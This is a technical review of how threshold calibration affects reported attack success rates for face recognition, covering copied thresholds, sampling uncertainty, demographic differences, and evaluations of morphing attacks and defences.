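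The threshold needed for a given FAR also depends on how many photographs the system has on file. If matching any one of them is enough, each additional photograph gives an impostor another chance to be accepted. To keep the FAR at 0.01 for the model IR152, Parlayıcı and colleagues had to raise the threshold from 0.228 with one stored photograph to 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine.

### Four thresholds copied since 2021

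Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed the evaluations of thirteen methods, published between 2021 and 2026, for altering photographs so that face recognition misidentifies the person. They read the code where it had been released. Ten of the thirteen evaluations used the same four thresholds, one for each of four models, with a stated false acceptance rate of 0.01. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, which was not in the survey, uses the same four values.

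The earliest copy of the values that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is from 25 July 2021, in the code for a makeup attack called Adv-Makeup. The code of seven later methods contains them to six decimal places, and two more papers quote them. None of the papers explains how the values were calculated.

The thirteen evaluations prepare photographs differently. Seven give the network the whole photograph, although one of these, Adv-Makeup, starts from photographs that were already aligned. Four crop the photograph to a box around the face, one aligns the face, and one does not document its preparation. The code for one method crops the face when it measures impersonation but uses the whole photograph when it measures dodging.

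To find out what FAR the copied thresholds really give, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored every pair among 500 unaltered portraits from the FFHQ dataset.

| Model | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, whole photographs | Actual FAR, whole photographs | Actual FAR, aligned crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
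| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

The copied thresholds are meant to give a FAR of 1%. They come fairly close on aligned crops, but on whole photographs they accept two to five times as many impostor pairs as intended.

FFHQ does not identify the people in its pictures, so this test assumed that no two portraits showed the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated it with one photograph each of 500 identified people from another dataset, CelebA-HQ. The copied thresholds gave FARs of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops. The 95% confidence intervals for whole photographs and aligned crops overlapped for FaceNet but not for the other three models.

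A carefully calibrated threshold can give a different FAR when a tester moves it to another pipeline. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated three newer models on aligned crops at a FAR of 1%, then applied the same thresholds to photographs prepared in other ways. The FAR stayed at 0.97–1.11% when they changed the size or width of the aligned crop, but rose to 1.34–2.68% on whole photographs and 2.56–8.86% when they cropped a box around the face without aligning it. They had expected the FAR for the unaligned box to fall between those for aligned crops and whole photographs.

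Shared thresholds are meant to let readers compare results across papers, but that also requires everyone to prepare the photographs in the same way. Published results for the same attack can differ widely even when the thresholds match. Two papers tested AMT-GAN, a makeup attack, on CelebA-HQ with the four copied thresholds. One reported success rates of 35.1%, 77.0%, 16.6% and 50.7% on the four models, and the other reported 12.1%, 53.3%, 4.9% and 48.0%. Image preparation may be only part of the reason, since neither paper documents the choice that caused the difference.

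### How a threshold that is too low distorts attack results

A threshold that is too low accepts too many pairs, so it inflates impersonation success and understates dodging success. In the invented system with normally distributed scores, the correct threshold for a FAR of 1% is 0.283, which gives success rates of 92.9% for impersonation and 25.0% for dodging. If the tester instead used a threshold of 0.211, which has a true FAR of 5.36% (the worst case in the table above), impersonation success would be 99.1% and dodging success would be 8.2%, about a third of its correct value.

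Parlayıcı and colleagues measured this effect on two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, both of which add digital makeup to a photograph. They ran each method themselves and scored the same altered photographs at the copied thresholds and at correct ones. On whole photographs, success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM, so more than half of the apparent successes depended on the threshold being too low.

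These results come from Parlayıcı and colleagues' own runs of the two methods, so they do not correct the published figures. The DiffAM paper reported an average success rate of 75.79%, but the researchers obtained 31.6% at the same thresholds. DiffAM's scoring code gave nearly the same result as theirs on the same photographs, so the difference must come from how the photographs were made. The published average covers five makeup styles and the released code uses one by default, but using all five closed only 15% of the gap.

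A wrong threshold can also distort the measured effect of other changes, such as how the images are cropped. At the copied thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate seemed to fall by 12.8 percentage points when the researchers switched from whole photographs to aligned crops. At correct thresholds it fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. For a standard dodging attack, the copied thresholds understated the loss from alignment as 19.3 points, when it was really 30.5.

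### Thresholds from commercial suppliers

A supplier's stated FAR may not hold on a customer's photographs either. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent 300 unaltered impostor pairs to Face++, a commercial service, and used the threshold that its documentation gives for a FAR of 0.1%. The service accepted five of the pairs, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.8%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The supplier may have measured its rate correctly on other photographs.

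The test of Amazon's service had the opposite problem. None of 300 impostor pairs scored above 10 on its scale of 0 to 100, so the measured FAR was zero at every threshold from 10 to 90. The sample was enough to establish only that the true FAR at these thresholds was probably below 1.22%. The threshold still greatly affected the attack results. One dodging attack succeeded 9% of the time at a threshold of 10, 54% at the default of 80 and 65% at 90. A paper could have reported any of these figures as the success rate at a FAR of no more than about 1%.

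### How many impostor pairs a threshold needs

If a test set has N impostor pairs and the intended FAR is a, the number of pairs that decide the threshold is:

k = N × a

If the pairs are independent and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is small, the standard error of the measured FAR is about 1/√k of its value, where k is the number of falsely accepted pairs. That is 10% for 100 such pairs and 50% for four.

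LFW has 3,000 impostor pairs, so a FAR of 0.001 corresponds to three false acceptances. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true FAR when the measured rate is as close as possible to the intended one, assuming the pairs are independent.

| Impostor pairs | Intended FAR | Pairs accepted | 95% interval for the true FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (LFW) | 1% | 30 | 0.68% to 1.42% |
| 3,000 (LFW) | 0.1% | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
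| 1,225 (50 people) | 0.1% | 1 | 0.002% to 0.45% |
| 8.4 million (4,096 people) | 1 in a million | 8 | 0.4 to 1.9 in a million |

This uncertainty also affects the attack success rate. In the invented example, impersonation success is 48% at a true FAR of 0.02% and 82% at 0.29%. A paper that set its threshold from three accepted pairs could report either figure as the success rate at a FAR of 0.1%. Attacking more photographs would not reduce this uncertainty, because the error is in the threshold.

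The third row is the sample in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*. The paper's threshold for a FAR of 0.001 has a sampling problem, because the highest one or two impostor scores determine it. It also has a pipeline problem, because those scores came from the original photographs, while the paper tested the attack on phone videos.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, describe two rules of thumb for how many errors a measured rate should rest on. The stricter rule, from speaker recognition testing, requires at least 30. The looser one, common in computer vision, requires ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62% in either direction. The lowest false acceptance rate that LFW can support is 0.01 under the stricter rule and about 0.0033 under the looser one.

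With one photograph each, G people give G(G − 1)/2 impostor pairs. Dai and colleagues calculate that the looser rule requires 448 people for a FAR of 0.0001, 1,415 for 0.00001 and 4,473 for 0.000001. Kim and colleagues used 4,096 people at a time for their strictest thresholds, so each draw falls slightly short of the 4,473. Averaging over 1,000 draws removes most of the variation due to who was picked, but all the draws come from the same 10,572 people, so if that collection is unusual, the average will be too.

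### Pairs that share a person

The intervals above are too narrow if the same person appears in many pairs. A given model scores some faces as similar to many others, and one such face can put many pairs over the threshold at once. With one photograph each of 500 people, every photograph appears in 499 pairs. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore give their sample size as 500 photographs, not 124,750 pairs.

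Dai and colleagues measure the problem by asking how many independent pairs would give an equally precise result. If p is the true FAR and Var is the variance of the measured rate, this effective number is:

N_eff = p(1 − p) / Var

For independent pairs, the variance is p(1 − p)/N and the effective number of pairs is N. When pairs share people, the variance is usually larger and the effective number smaller. In theory, the effective number can fall to about half the number of people.

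Dai and colleagues calculated the effective number for IJB-C, a benchmark often used at low FARs. It has about 15.6 million impostor comparisons between 3,531 people. Many comparisons repeat the same pair of people, because there are only about 6.2 million different pairs. At a FAR of one in a million, the comparisons were as informative as 2.7 million independent ones. A threshold set from 15 or 16 false acceptances is therefore only as precise as one set from fewer than three independent false acceptances.

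Ordinary confidence intervals can lead testers to see differences that do not exist. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two algorithms with the same true FAR of 0.1, using 50 people with five images each. In one such test, an interval that treated the image pairs as independent suggested that one algorithm was worse, as did two methods that estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data.

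Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that still works when errors are rare, with the variance adjusted for people who appear in several pairs. In their simulations, only this method gave reliable intervals both when error rates were close to zero and when pairs shared people. Two resampling methods worked well only when errors were not too rare, which makes them less suitable for the strict thresholds where the uncertainty is greatest.

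### Wrong labels and familiar faces

A larger sample does not help if some of its labels are wrong. When one person's photographs are filed under two names, a comparison between the two sets counts as an impostor pair but scores like a genuine one. Dai and colleagues point out that such pairs determine the strictest thresholds. In a sample of 8.4 million pairs, eight mislabelled ones would be enough to set the threshold for a FAR of one in a million.

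Mislabelled pairs could help explain why the threshold that Kim and colleagues estimated for ArcFace jumps so sharply at a FAR of one in a million, but so could real lookalikes. If mislabelled pairs are responsible, the strictest threshold is too high and its true FAR is below one in a million. Impersonation would then be easier at the correct threshold than the published success rates suggest.

Test faces that the model saw in training cause the opposite error. Training lowers the similarity scores between photographs of different people, especially people in the training data. Impostor pairs made from those people therefore have unusually low top scores, so a threshold calibrated on them is too low for strangers.

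Dai and colleagues measured the effect with a model trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs. They tested it on another large collection, MS1MV3, and their automatic check flagged 88.6% of the people in it as also present in WebFace42M. When they removed the flagged people and recalibrated, the false rejection rate rose 3.6-fold at a FAR of 0.0001, 6.3-fold at 0.00001 and 13.9-fold at 0.000001. Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect. The overlap in this test is unusually large, but smaller overlaps are common. The same check flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, and a manual review of 100 of them suggested the real figure was about 10%.

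LFW also overlaps with training data. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 46.93% of the people in LFW in MS1MV2, a training set for two of the models that Kim and colleagues attacked. Kim and colleagues took their impostor pairs from CASIA-WebFace partly to avoid such overlap.

### Age, sex and region of birth

Testers often form impostor pairs at random, so many of them compare a man with a woman or a teenager with a pensioner. These pairs rarely score highly. If a share m of the pairs match in age, sex and origin, the overall rate is:

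FAR = m × FAR of matched pairs + (1 − m) × FAR of other pairs

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of people from two sexes, five age groups and five regions. About one random pair in 50 then matches on all three. In the extreme case where only these matched pairs reached the threshold, a FAR of 0.1% across all random pairs would mean a FAR of 5% for matched pairs. Someone who wanted to use a stolen passport would probably choose one whose owner was of the same sex and a similar age.

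NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results last updated in March 2025, compares good-quality portraits of pairs of different people matched by sex, age group and region of birth. NIST fixes one threshold per algorithm to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then lists the lowest and highest rates for any group and the ratio between them. According to NIST, the rates differ because some algorithms generally give higher impostor scores to some groups. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group. The differences occur even with good photographs, so better ones would not eliminate them.

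NIST (2019) found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a more extreme example from a later NIST report. At a threshold where the false match rate was one in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50, it was about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. The rate for the women was about 700 times as high, though most groups differ by much less.

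Unequal FARs also make a single attack success rate hard to interpret. Suppose the invented system has two equally large groups of users, and all impostor pairs are within a group. Every kind of score is on average 0.05 lower than before in group A and 0.05 higher in group B. A threshold of 0.389 gives an overall FAR of 0.1%, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
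| FAR | 0.005% | 0.195% | 0.1% |
| Impersonation ASR | 31.5% | 77.9% | 54.7% |
| Dodging ASR | 81.2% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

A paper that tested the attack mostly on group A would report an impersonation rate of about 32%, and one that used mostly group B would report about 78%. Both could correctly state that the system's overall FAR was 0.1%. The example assumes that attacked scores shift by as much as impostor scores do. A tester would have to check this assumption for a real attack.

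The average of 54.7% is the success rate of an attacker who picks targets at random. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate would choose someone from group B and succeed 77.9% of the time.

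## Comparing recognition systems at the same false acceptance rate

Researchers usually compare face recognition systems by setting each threshold to the same false acceptance rate (FAR), running the same attack on every system and ranking them by success rate. Even when every threshold is set correctly, this comparison can make a system that is better at telling strangers apart look easier to fool. Its impostor scores are lower, so it reaches the same FAR at a lower threshold, and an attack can pass with a lower score.

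### How a more accurate system can look weaker

Take two invented systems with normally distributed scores. On both, genuine pairs score 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean impostor score | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Threshold for FAR 0.001 | 0.409 | 0.236 |
| FRR at that threshold | 2.8% | 0.014% |

Each system's threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above its mean impostor score. An attack image that scores 0.30 against its target on both systems fools only System 2, even though that system is better at telling strangers apart and rejects far fewer genuine users. If the attack's scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, it succeeds 8.7% of the time against System 1 and 78.7% against System 2.

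The operator of System 2 could also use a threshold of 0.409. The FRR would then be 2.8%, the same as System 1's, and the attack would succeed 8.7% of the time on both systems. System 2 would accept only about one ordinary impostor in 70 million.

Matching the systems on FAR instead of FRR can reverse their ranking. Suppose System 2 also gives the attack images lower scores, averaging 0.20 instead of 0.30. At the same FAR, the attack still succeeds more often against System 2 (32.5%) than against System 1 (8.7%). At the same FRR, it succeeds against System 2 less than 0.5% of the time.

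For dodging attacks, comparing systems at equal FARs favours the more accurate one. If a photograph scores 0.30 against another picture of the same person, System 1 fails to match the two, but System 2 still matches them.

Two systems' attack success rates can be compared at the same FAR, where both admit the same share of ordinary impostors, or at the same FRR, where both reject the same share of honest users. If a rule fixes the FAR, an operator who replaces System 1 with System 2 will admit more attackers. That is a reason to change the rule or the threshold, but not to keep System 1.

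### Morphs and the Frontex guideline

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from face morphing. In many countries, passport applicants supply their own photograph. An applicant can submit a morph, an image that blends their face with an accomplice's. Automated gates compare the stored photograph with a live picture, so both people may then be able to use the passport.

*Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, call for face recognition at these gates to have a FAR of 0.1% and an FRR below 5%. Researchers who study morphing often set the FAR to 0.1% without checking whether the FRR is below 5%.

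A morph succeeds only if the system matches it to both contributors. The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate, or morph match rate for short. Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *MorphGuard*, give a formula that, for two contributors, amounts to:

morph match rate(τ) = (1/M) Σ 1{min(s₁, s₂) ≥ τ}

Here M is the number of morphs, and s₁ and s₂ are a morph's similarity scores with its two contributors. The result depends on the lower score, so a morph that scores 0.62 with one person and 0.33 with the other fails at a threshold of 0.36.

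*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) reports separate acceptance rates for the contributor each morph resembles more and the one it resembles less. A morph that passes as the less similar person also passes as the other, so the lower rate is the morph match rate, the share of morphs that pass as both. A large gap between the rates means that many morphs pass as only one contributor.

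At a gate, the camera may take several pictures of each traveller. Testers can count a morph as successful if at least one picture of each contributor matches it, or only if every picture does. Ferrara and colleagues instead report a table, the morphing attack potential, which gives the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least r pictures on at least c systems. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 now recommends this measure.

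None of these figures includes the honest travellers whom the system rejects. A relative rate adds them:

relative rate(τ) = morph match rate(τ) + FRR(τ)

A lower sum is better. A system that accepts everybody and a system that rejects everybody both score 1, so a tester cannot get a good result by rejecting everyone. *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023 standard calls this sum the "relative impostor attack presentation accept rate".

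In *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks*, Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues (2020) object that the sum of the morph match rate and the false rejection rate (FRR) still depends on the threshold and gives accepted morphs and rejected travellers equal weight. They prefer to plot the morph match rate against the FRR, which lets each operator choose the balance between the two errors.

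### Evidence that accurate systems accept more morphs

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks*, Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2020) tested three neural networks and two older recognition methods at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. They concluded that the more accurate systems were more vulnerable. The table gives match rates for morphs made with one common tool on three collections of photographs, with the morph as the stored image.

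| System | Accuracy on LFW | FRLL | FERET | FRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 83.3% | 41.1% | 6.9% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 11.9% |
| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| Gabor (older method) | – | 87.2% | 66.6% | 7.1% |
| ISV (older method) | – | 59.8% | 44.8% | 4.2% |

FaceNet accepts more of these morphs than VGG-Face on all three collections, which fits the conclusion. The rest of the table fits it less well. ArcFace and FaceNet differ in accuracy on LFW by about six of 6,000 pairs, and their order by morphs accepted is reversed on FRGC. The Gabor method, Sarkar and colleagues' classical baseline, accepts the most morphs on two of the three collections.

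Others reported the same trend. In 2020 Mei Ngan of NIST said that more accurate algorithms were more vulnerable to morphing, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. The article adds that the algorithms most likely to reject a morph were also the most likely to reject a true match. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) cites a later NIST report for the trend and calls it the "morphing attack paradox".

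A weak system may accept few morphs because its FRR is high. Ferrara and colleagues set four open-source models to a FAR of 0.1% and tested them on 5,748 morphs, using ten live pictures of each contributor. Only 1.3% of the morphs matched both contributors on all four models, even when one matching picture of each contributor was enough. But three of the models rejected 27% to 32% of genuine pairs, and the fourth, ArcFace, rejected 6.0%. Ferrara and colleagues point out that those three would be unusable at a real gate and that their high FRRs make the morphs look less dangerous. They recommend testing only systems that meet both parts of the Frontex guideline and recognise faces about equally well.

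Sarkar and colleagues did not report false rejection rates for their systems, so their results cannot show whether VGG-Face was good at detecting morphs or just rejected more people overall.

### Two algorithms compared at equal FAR and equal FRR

Marriott and colleagues, three of whom worked at the face recognition supplier IDEMIA, made both comparisons on the same morphs. They tested an algorithm from 2017 and a more accurate ArcFace-based one from 2019. For each of 5,478 people in LFW, they picked the most similar of 50 randomly chosen others as the accomplice. They made "midpoint" morphs by blending the two faces inside an image generator, and "biometric" morphs by adjusting the generated face until another recognition network gave it a feature vector close to both people's.

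At a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the newer algorithm's false rejection rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.73% for the older one. Marriott and colleagues then raised the newer algorithm's threshold until its false rejection rate was also 0.73%.

| | Older algorithm | Newer, same FRR | Newer, same FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRR | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.25% |
| FAR, per million | 10 | 1.81 | 10 |
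| Midpoint morphs accepted | 1.99% | 0.07% | 2.96% |
| Biometric morphs accepted | 3.88% | 0.00% | 2.34% |

The newer algorithm looks about 50% more vulnerable to midpoint morphs than the older one when both are set to the same false acceptance rate, but it accepts almost none of them when both are set to the same false rejection rate.

The midpoint row, read from left to right, shows the change in two steps. With the FRR fixed, the newer algorithm lowers the morph match rate by 1.92 percentage points. Lowering its threshold to bring the FAR back to one in 100,000 then raises the rate by 2.89 points, which leaves it higher than the older algorithm's. For biometric morphs, the rate falls by 3.88 points and then rises by 2.34, so the newer algorithm has the lower rate even at the same FAR.

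Marriott and colleagues therefore advise operators to consider morphs as well as the FAR when they set the threshold. An FRR of 0.73% is well within the 5% that Frontex allows, so the change would cause few false rejections on these photographs. ArcFace's results on AgeDB suggest that it could cause many more at a border, where a passport photograph may be years old.

### A lower threshold or a better-preserved identity

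The morphing paradox has two explanations. One is that a network that separates strangers better needs a lower threshold for the same false acceptance rate. The other is that accurate networks are better at recognising people in altered photographs, including morphs, which blend photographs of two people. A network that can match faces despite differences in age, lighting and camera quality may also match a morph to both people despite traces of blending. Scherhag, Busch and colleagues (2019) favour the second explanation, attributing the vulnerability to face recognition's intended ability to generalise.

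The results from Marriott and colleagues support the first explanation. The newer algorithm separated morph scores from genuine scores better than the older one, which is the opposite of what the second explanation predicts. The separation between strangers and genuine pairs improved even more, and the threshold fell far enough to cancel the gain in separating morphs.

The threshold also cancelled a gain when Ibsen and colleagues averaged ArcFace's similarity scores with the output of a separate morph detector. Averaging lowered the morphs' scores, but it lowered the threshold for each FAR too, so the system still accepted the morphs. At a FAR of 0.1%, the relative rate was 76% both with and without the detector.

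There is also a geometric reason why separating strangers better does not stop the best morphs. If two people's photographs have a cosine similarity of s, the image that matches both equally well has a feature vector halfway between theirs, and its score with each is:

√((1 + s) / 2)

For the average pair of strangers, the highest score that any image can reach with both photographs at once is 0.742 on System 1 and 0.714 on System 2. System 2, the better system, lowers this limit by only 0.028, but its threshold for a FAR of 0.001 is lower by 0.173. Both limits are far above the thresholds. Real morphs may not reach these limits, and a new photograph of a contributor will usually score lower against the morph than the photograph used to make it. But *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) found that a neural network could be trained to generate images close to the worst case when the recognition model's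 parameters were known.

Testing at an equal false rejection rate (FRR) can show whether more accurate systems accept more morphs because of their lower thresholds or because of their features. A tester would set each system's threshold to reject the same share of genuine pairs, then count how many of the same morphs each system accepts. If the more accurate systems now accept fewer morphs, the lower threshold explains why they accepted more at an equal false acceptance rate. If they still accept more, their features must preserve more of both identities, relative to how well they recognise a genuine user.

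Marriott and colleagues ran this test on only two algorithms, which also differed in design, and compared each morph with the photographs used to make it. A better version would train one network on increasing amounts of data, so that little besides accuracy varied, and would compare each morph with new photographs of the contributors. It would also cover several false rejection rates, because the result might differ between them.

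### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 findings about particular morphs are out of date. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that morphs from an image generator posed no significant threat, because ArcFace accepted at most 9.8% of them when they served as the stored image. *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) also started from FRLL photographs and used a nominal FAR of 0.1%, but its ArcFace model accepted 70.8% of morphs from one newer generator, MIPGAN-II, and 92.3% of those from another, MorDIFF.

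Even for the same older morphing tool, the attack success rate against ArcFace was 95.6% in the 2026 study and 59.8% in the 2020 one. These figures are not comparable, despite the same nominal false acceptance rate, because the studies set their thresholds using different photographs and the 2020 threshold for FRLL depended on only about two impostor pairs.

The best commercial systems are also vulnerable to morphs. Di Domenico and colleagues tested three top performers in NIST's evaluation, using the thresholds that the suppliers recommend for a FAR of 0.1%. On one collection of real faces, 98.7% of the morphs from their new method matched both contributors on all three systems. For seven existing methods, the share ranged from 70.2% to 95.9%. Ferrara and colleagues measured only 1.3% with weaker models. The gap is consistent with the paradox, but the two studies used different faces and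 mostly different morphing methods.

Paulo and colleagues compared four modern models on morphs before and after printing and scanning, as happens in some passport offices. They took the thresholds from LFW and kept them fixed. The table gives the results for MIPGAN-II morphs.

| Model | FAR 1%, digital | FAR 0.1%, digital | FAR 0.1%, printed and scanned at 600 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 95.3% | 83.2% | 81.2% |
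| ElasticFace | 95.3% | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| MagFace | 93.4% | 76.6% | 93.5% |
| ArcFace | 93.0% | 70.8% | 89.2% |

At a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%, CurricularFace accepts the most digital morphs and the fewest printed ones. The ranking of recognition systems at a single FAR can therefore depend on whether the morphs are digital or have been printed and scanned.

The thresholds were the same in the last two columns, so something else raised ArcFace's rate by 18 points. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing and scanning smooth away the fine traces of morphing but leave the broader features that identify the contributors. This gives some support to the idea that a better-preserved identity matters. But printing and scanning might also raise the scores between different people when there is no attack, in which case the true FAR would no longer be 0.1%. Impostor scores for the printed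 photographs would show whether this happens.

### Recalibrating a defended model

Training a model on attacked images or morphs also changes the scores of ordinary pairs, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false acceptance rate.

Suppose a useless defence halves every score. The invented system used earlier has a threshold of 0.359 for a FAR of 0.001. If the tester kept that threshold, impersonation success would fall from 69.6% to almost zero. The system would also reject 88% of genuine pairs if their scores had averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, before being halved. Recalibrating to the same FAR would lower the threshold to about 0.18 and return every rate to its original value.

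Ibsen and colleagues did recalibrate, setting each threshold from more than two million impostor comparisons. They added a small network that converts an existing model's feature vectors into new ones. They trained it with either triplet loss, which pushes morphs away from their contributors, or TetraLoss, which also keeps different people apart. The table shows the results for ArcFace, counting each accepted attack attempt as a success. The original model's FRR was close to zero throughout, so its attack rates are approximate.

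| Model and FAR | Attacks accepted | FRR | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.1% | about 76% | close to 0% | 76% |
| Triplet loss, 0.1% | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| TetraLoss, 0.1% | 27% | 1% | 28% |
| Original, 0.001% | about 28% | close to 0% | 28% |
| TetraLoss, 0.001% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Triplet loss has the lowest attack success rate at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% and a slightly better relative rate than TetraLoss. But it also rejects one honest traveller in six, more than three times the rate Frontex allows. Ibsen and colleagues consider that many rejections impractical at a crowded border. Readers can see this problem only because they reported the false rejection rate.

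When both models are set to an FAR of 0.1%, TetraLoss cuts the attack rate by about 49 percentage points. But on these photographs, the original model achieves nearly the same attack rate with a stricter threshold and no retraining, and it still rejects almost no genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues argue that stricter thresholds generally lead to unacceptable FRRs, and they call for tests on more varied photographs. The original model might lose its advantage on harder photographs.

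MorphGuard, the defence by Medvedev and Gonçalves, trains a network on both morphs and ordinary photographs, with a setting that controls how tightly morphs must cluster with their contributors. They compared six values of this setting, at fixed FRRs, with a baseline that treats morphs like other photographs. At an FRR of 1%, the baseline morph match rates were between 82% and 89% across six kinds of morph, and the value they recommend lowered them by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. At a FAR of 0.1%, it raised the FRR from 9.9% to 10.6% on LFW but lowered it from 31.5% to 15.7% on their own set of document-style photographs.

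Medvedev and Gonçalves also applied the method to a network they had trained without morphs. At fixed FRRs of 1% and 0.1%, the morph match rate rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five, although they describe a modest increase in robustness in most tests.

The choice of FRR also affected the ranking of the defences. One setting had the lowest morph match rate of all seven models at an FRR of 1%, for every kind of morph. At an FRR of 0.1%, the same setting had the second highest rate for every kind, below only the undefended baseline.

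## Measures that do not depend on a single threshold

Rankings of attacks, recognition systems and defences can all change when the threshold changes. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that cover many thresholds or need none. Each avoids some problems of a single attack success rate (ASR) but loses information that an operator needs.

### The curve of attack success against false acceptance

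Plotting the ASR against the false acceptance rate (FAR) lets readers look up the success rate at the FAR they use and see whether the curves of two attacks cross. *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014) describes this plot as a way to compare how easily systems accept spoofs, which are fake samples such as a printed photograph held up to a camera. The FAR axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear axis from 0 to 1, every FAR below 0.01 falls within the first hundredth of the width.

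A full curve can also show a vulnerability to spoofing that the ordinary FAR does not measure. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) simulated spoofs against a system that checks both face and fingerprint. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted about 10% of face spoofs and 70% of fingerprint spoofs.

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked impostor pair. It depends little on how well the attack does at strict thresholds, because FARs up to 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

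In the invented system used earlier, impostor scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One attack's scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and another's average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The areas under the ROC curve are 0.997 and 0.993, but at a FAR of 0.001, the first attack succeeds 69.6% of the time and the second 0.2%.

*Doctor Trigger* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method for detecting altered faces. For faces swapped by the program SimSwap, the area under the detection curve was 0.992 on one dataset, but the method caught only 73.4% of these faces when limited to wrongly flagging one in a thousand unaltered faces.

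Chingovska and colleagues also object to comparing systems by reading two curves at the same error rate. A reader who does this chooses each threshold from the same scores that measure the result, while a real operator must choose it beforehand from other data. They recommend setting the threshold on a development set and measuring the errors on a separate test set. A tester can still show a curve by choosing thresholds for several FARs on the development set and plotting the rates they give on the test set.

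### The shift in similarity

Another approach is to measure how far an attack moves the score. If x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one and r the photograph it is compared with, the shift is:

shift = s(x′, r) − s(x, r)

An impersonator wants a large increase in the score, and a dodger wants a large decrease. The average shift in score can be computed without a threshold, and it can keep growing after the success rate has reached 100%.

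Parlayıcı and colleagues used a related measure to test how much less effective a dodging attack is when a system aligns and crops the face. They altered 300 portraits at six perturbation budgets and scored the same files as whole photographs and as aligned crops, with a separate threshold for each.

| Budget (out of 255) | Success, whole photographs | Success lost on aligned crops | Cosine gap |
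|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 points | 0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 points | 0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 points | 0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

Across attack budgets, the loss in success varies 8.2-fold, while the gap in cosine similarity varies only 1.34-fold. At the smallest budget the attack rarely works, so its success rate can't fall much. At the largest, most photographs are so far below the threshold that a small rise in similarity doesn't bring them back above it. This tendency of the success rate to change little near 0% and 100% is called saturation. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same pattern with a second attack, for which the two measures varied 14-fold and 1.58-fold.

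The cosine gap does not depend on either threshold. Let W stand for whole photographs and A for aligned crops. The margin by which a dodging attack succeeds is the threshold minus the score:

m_W = τ_W − s_W and m_A = τ_A − s_A

Moving from whole photographs to aligned crops changes the margin by:

m_A − m_W = (τ_A − τ_W) − (s_A − s_W)

Parlayıcı and colleagues compare each altered photograph with its own original. Without an attack, the two are identical and score 1 in both pipelines, so the margin changes by τ_A − τ_W. That part comes only from the calibration. Subtracting it leaves:

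(m_A − m_W) − (τ_A − τ_W) = s_W − s_A

The subtraction cancels the thresholds, so the result does not depend on whether they were calibrated correctly. This matters because the study found errors in widely copied thresholds. In one test, an attack's average margin fell by 0.061, but 0.043 of that came from the change of threshold.

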